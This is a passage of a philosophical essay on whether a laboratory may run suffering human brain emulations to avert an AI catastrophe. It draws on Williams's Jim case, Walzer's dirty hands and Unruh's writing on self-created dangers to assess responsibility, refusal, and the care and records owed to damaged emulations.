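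This argument assumes that the more people contribute to causing an outcome, the more responsible they are for it. The philosopher Ingmar Persson rejects this. According to Woollard's review of his book, Persson thinks we are responsible for the outcomes of our practical deliberation, and that helping people matters as much as not harming them. On this view, an engineer who thinks the project over and declines would be responsible for the results, just like one who accepts. But even if Persson is right, the engineer who accepts knows that a mind will suffer for a month, while the one who declines gives up a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe.

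Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes a case in which refusing has much clearer consequences. Jim, a traveller, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty randomly chosen villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, as an honoured guest, kills the other one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty.

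Utilitarians think it is obvious that Jim should accept. Williams allows that perhaps he should, but denies that this is obvious, because each of us seems specially responsible for what we do ourselves. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, he calls the opposing view "negative responsibility". On that view, Jim is responsible for the worse outcome if he knows that refusing will lead to it. Williams agrees that the dead villagers' relatives could truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented the deaths. But Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he claimed that Jim had left him no alternative.

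An AI company that caused a catastrophe could not blame the people who declined to build an emulation, because their refusal would not have made the company do anything. They also have better reasons to refuse than Jim, who in Bernard Williams's example can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. The person Jim shoots would have died anyway, the captives want him to accept, and nineteen people will certainly live. The emulations are in no danger until the laboratory starts them, and the project will almost certainly save nobody.

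### What someone who refuses answers for

Williams does not think Jim could excuse himself by saying that the shooting was none of his business, and the same applies to people who refuse to join the laboratory. They should be able to explain why they refused and show that they took the danger seriously. If they had money or skills that could have reduced the danger without hurting anyone, they may also have to explain how they used those resources.

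Critics might call an engineer who refuses to sacrifice an emulation squeamish, and say the engineer cares more about keeping clean hands than about saving lives. Williams thinks this charge is unsettling but proves very little. He considers Jim, who can save nineteen people by shooting one. If Jim's horror at the shooting were only an unpleasant feeling, it would hardly matter beside nineteen lives. But his horror expresses his belief that the shooting would be wrong, and calling him squeamish does not show that the belief is false. Likewise, the engineer refuses because of what would happen to the emulation, not to avoid sleepless nights.

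The relatives' complaint against Jim would also usually be false if survivors of a catastrophe made it against the engineer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent without the project, and the project would cut it by 3 in a million. If the catastrophe then happens, the chance that the project would have prevented it is

0.000003 ÷ 0.2 = 0.000015

or about 1 in 67,000. The engineer could honestly reply that the project would almost certainly have made no difference. If the project would instead have cut the risk by ten percentage points, the complaint would have an even chance of being true, and a refusal would need a much better defence.

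A person's job also matters. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, suggests that most of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things. Politicians have given up some of that right by seeking office, and a leader who refuses to do anything wrong may fail in the duties of that office. So a minister responsible for preventing AI disasters would have more to answer for after rejecting the project than an engineer would after turning down a job there, though the minister might still be right to reject it.

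### Many hands

Suppose 200 people work on the standing project. Some preserve and slice the brain, some correct the tracing, others write the neuron model, and an operator starts the runs. Each can say they did only a small part. This is the problem of many hands, in which an organisation does something terrible although no member seems to have done enough to deserve the blame.

Responsibility for the distress can't be divided equally among the people involved, with each answering for 150 days, or as much as five versions endure. If two people hold a third under water, each is guilty of the whole killing. Similarly, the operator and the engineers who designed the runs may each be fully responsible for the same version's distress, while someone who helped without knowing what the runs involved may bear very little responsibility.

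For the same reason, the executives, investors and officials who recklessly contributed to an AI catastrophe could each deserve serious blame, even if it had many causes. People who had merely declined to build emulations would deserve less blame because they did not help to cause the catastrophe, regardless of how many others did.

Staff might also say that somebody else would have taken their place. That excuse is no better than it would be for the assassin whose colleague stood ready to shoot. It is stronger in another of Williams's cases, in which George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job developing them that would otherwise go to someone more zealous. An engineer might similarly join the laboratory to stop runs early, which could leave the versions much better off. This is a good reason to take the job only if the engineer will have that power and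 use it, because an engineer who leaves every version running for 30 days is doing what the replacement would have done.

An organisation can remain responsible for what it did after the people involved have left. Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, gives the example of a government that funds coal-fired power stations and, 50 years later, has a chance to combat climate change. If it does nothing, it lets its own earlier conduct do harm, even though different people are now in charge. Similarly, a new director of the laboratory would not be to blame for what a predecessor did, but would take over whatever the laboratory owed its victims.

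### A danger of the laboratory's own making

In the builder variant, the laboratory is developing the kind of general AI it fears. It might compare itself to Foot's trolley driver, who will kill somebody whichever way the trolley goes and should therefore kill fewer. On this view, the laboratory must choose between two harms that it would itself cause, and tormenting 1,000 minds is much less bad than killing billions of people.

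Persson and Jason Hanna have studied what people should do about harms they have already set in motion. In a case that Unruh discusses, you put poison in a teapot this morning, and your victim will drink from it this afternoon unless you give a warning. Keeping quiet would let your earlier act become a killing, though it would not be a second killing. If you had time either to warn your victim or to save two strangers from drowning, it seems you should warn your victim. Letting yourself do harm therefore seems worse than merely allowing harm.

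Now suppose two people will drink the tea, and you can reach them in time only by driving over someone trapped in the road. It seems you may not drive over that person, even though you will otherwise have killed two people. So failing to prevent harm from your own earlier act seems easier to justify than doing harm now.

A laboratory that had already released a dangerous system would be more like the poisoner than the trolley driver, and running the emulations would be like driving over the person in the road. In the builder variant, though, the laboratory is still working on its system and could stop, so it does not have to choose between two harms. If others then built such a system, the remaining danger would come from them, and the laboratory would be in the same position as in the debugging variant.

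The laboratory may not be sure that its system is dangerous. Unruh considers a poisoner who put white powder in a cup of tea but cannot remember whether it was arsenic or sugar. The poisoner can either go back and pour the tea away or save five strangers. Unruh thinks the poisoner may go back even if only 75 per cent certain that the powder was arsenic. A laboratory that fears its own system has a similar reason to deal with it before looking for other ways to help humanity.

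Persson doubts that these judgements make sense. He thinks it is self-indulgent for people to care more about harm they have caused than about equally serious harm caused by others, and he finds it mysterious that the present moment should matter so much. Woollard replies that what people do now reflects their present decisions, whereas they can only limit the effects of what they did earlier. Unruh adds that people have special obligations to those they have wrongly endangered, and even to those they can foresee endangering. For example, someone prone to drunk driving should book a taxi before going out, even if donating the fare to a good charity could have saved a life.

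These replies give the laboratory a reason to make greater sacrifices of its own. It should be willing to lose money, abandon its system and warn everyone who might be in danger. But the drunk driver may not force a stranger to provide a lift, and the laboratory's obligations to its potential victims likewise do not entitle it to make emulations bear the burden of its mistake.

The builder laboratory cannot plead self-defence either. Bradley and Saad consider this plea for OpenMind, which might say that it destroys copies of Emma because they could threaten humanity. They reply that Emma is harmless in her early stages, and that even later the company would be acting like someone who assassinates innocent scientists because of what they might one day do. OpenMind also created Emma knowing the danger, so it can hardly claim self-defence for killing her. The builder laboratory has an even weaker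 case because the emulations it torments are not the source of the danger.

The hardest case would be one in which the laboratory's system had escaped, nobody could recall it, and only an emulation could stop it. A rule that the laboratory may never use a danger it created to justify running emulations would stop it from benefiting from its own fault, but would be harsh on the people in danger, who did not build the system. If an outside team could justify running the emulations to save those people, perhaps the laboratory could too. It would still be to blame for making the experiments necessary, and would have to answer for the emulations' distress as well as the danger.

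Hanna describes a case that bears on whether the laboratory should stop once it has begun. In it, you set off a threat to five people last week. You have since pressed a button that will save them by killing someone else, and a second button would cancel both the rescue and the killing. Hanna thinks that if you should not have pressed the first button, you must now press the second. Unruh is less sure, because the five are no longer under threat and the second button would endanger them again. That doubt does not apply to a laboratory that stops at version 400, because it would not yet have made anyone safe. If it was wrong to start, it should stop, and it should avoid contracts or automated systems that would make stopping impossible.

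### Dirty hands

Suppose the emergency is real and the laboratory is right to run the distressed version. Walzer argues that someone can do the right thing and still be guilty of a wrong, which he calls having "dirty hands". In his main example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Terrorists have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within 24 hours, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but orders it to save the people in the buildings.

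Walzer thinks the politician has committed a moral crime and should acknowledge it, and perhaps do penance. Feeling very bad is not enough. The politician is unlike the soldier Augustine described, who was saddened by killing in a just war but did not think he had done wrong. A politician who felt no guilt would be worse, and we might not want one who could never give the order.

Utilitarians find this confused, because if ordering the torture was the best available choice, they see nothing to be guilty of. Part of Walzer's idea is easy to defend against them. If you break a stranger's window to reach a phone and call an ambulance, you have done the right thing, but you should pay for the window. The emergency overrode the stranger's claim without erasing it. Similarly, a sufficiently grave emergency might override an emulation's right not to be tormented, but the laboratory would still owe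 the emulation something. It is less clear whether the staff should also consider themselves guilty, but they would be mistaken to think they had done the emulation no wrong.

Walzer wrote about politics, but Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, argues that the problem is not limited to politicians. A laboratory could easily misuse the idea, because staff might treat their guilt as proof that they are serious and therefore entitled to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes W. H. Auden's line about "The conscious acceptance of guilt in the necessary murder". Accepting guilt does not help the victim or make the murder necessary. The way staff treated the versions they had damaged would be a better sign of their sincerity.

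### What the laboratory owes to damaged emulations

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". It might be wrong to switch them off, and he is unsure whether researchers could store them while trying to make a better version. The duty would exist whether or not the laboratory was justified in creating them, just as parents must care for a child whatever their reasons for having it.

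The most urgent form of care is to pause the program and look for a repair. If the staff found only a partial repair, they could restart the emulation with virtual painkillers. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg suggests that researchers may need to enrich the simulated surroundings if emulations find them boring. A human emulation would also need company and something worthwhile to do.

Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, also worries that researchers who are not allowed to switch off damaged emulations could end up with many "patients" who use a lot of resources, contribute nothing to the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure.

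Storing the versions would be far cheaper than running them. If each version needs ten bytes for each of roughly 100 trillion synapses, it takes up 1,000 terabytes. At $50 a terabyte, the disks for all 1,000 versions would cost $50 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the original computing bill. The laboratory would have to replace the disks every few years, but it could not plausibly say that it had deleted anyone for lack of money.

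A lab might defend deleting an emulation as euthanasia. Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence of OpenMind, that its other harms leave some copies of Emma worse off alive than dead. Doctors can sometimes end a patient's suffering only by letting the patient die, but an engineer can end an emulation's suffering by pausing it. Sandberg points out that death is bad partly because it irreversibly stops experience and identity. A pause can be reversed, so it is usually less regrettable than deletion.

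A permanent pause would be little different from death. Bradley and Saad ask when a company should make backups and what would prevent anyone from eventually destroying them. The laboratory could save each version at the first sign of distress, before further damage. Before the first run, it could also give an independent trust enough money to store the versions, keep looking for ways to repair them and support those it could restart. Like the institutions that Chomanski favours, a trust would not rely on the staff's goodwill, and it would still work if the laboratory went bankrupt.

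The trustees would have to decide when a repair was good enough. Restarting a version too early could cause more distress, while changing it too much might replace it with somebody else, who would benefit in its place. Once a version could understand its situation, the trustees should tell it what had happened and let it choose whether to continue. If it wanted to stop for good, the laboratory's wish to make amends would be no reason to keep it running.

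The laboratory also owes all its victims, including any it can still help, a public account of what it did to them. In the standing case, it has deleted 999 versions, so it can't repair or compensate them, but it can preserve a record of each one and admit that it harmed them. It could apologise to version 1,000, the working emulation, for creating it in this way, but that version would have no authority to forgive the laboratory on behalf of the deleted ones.
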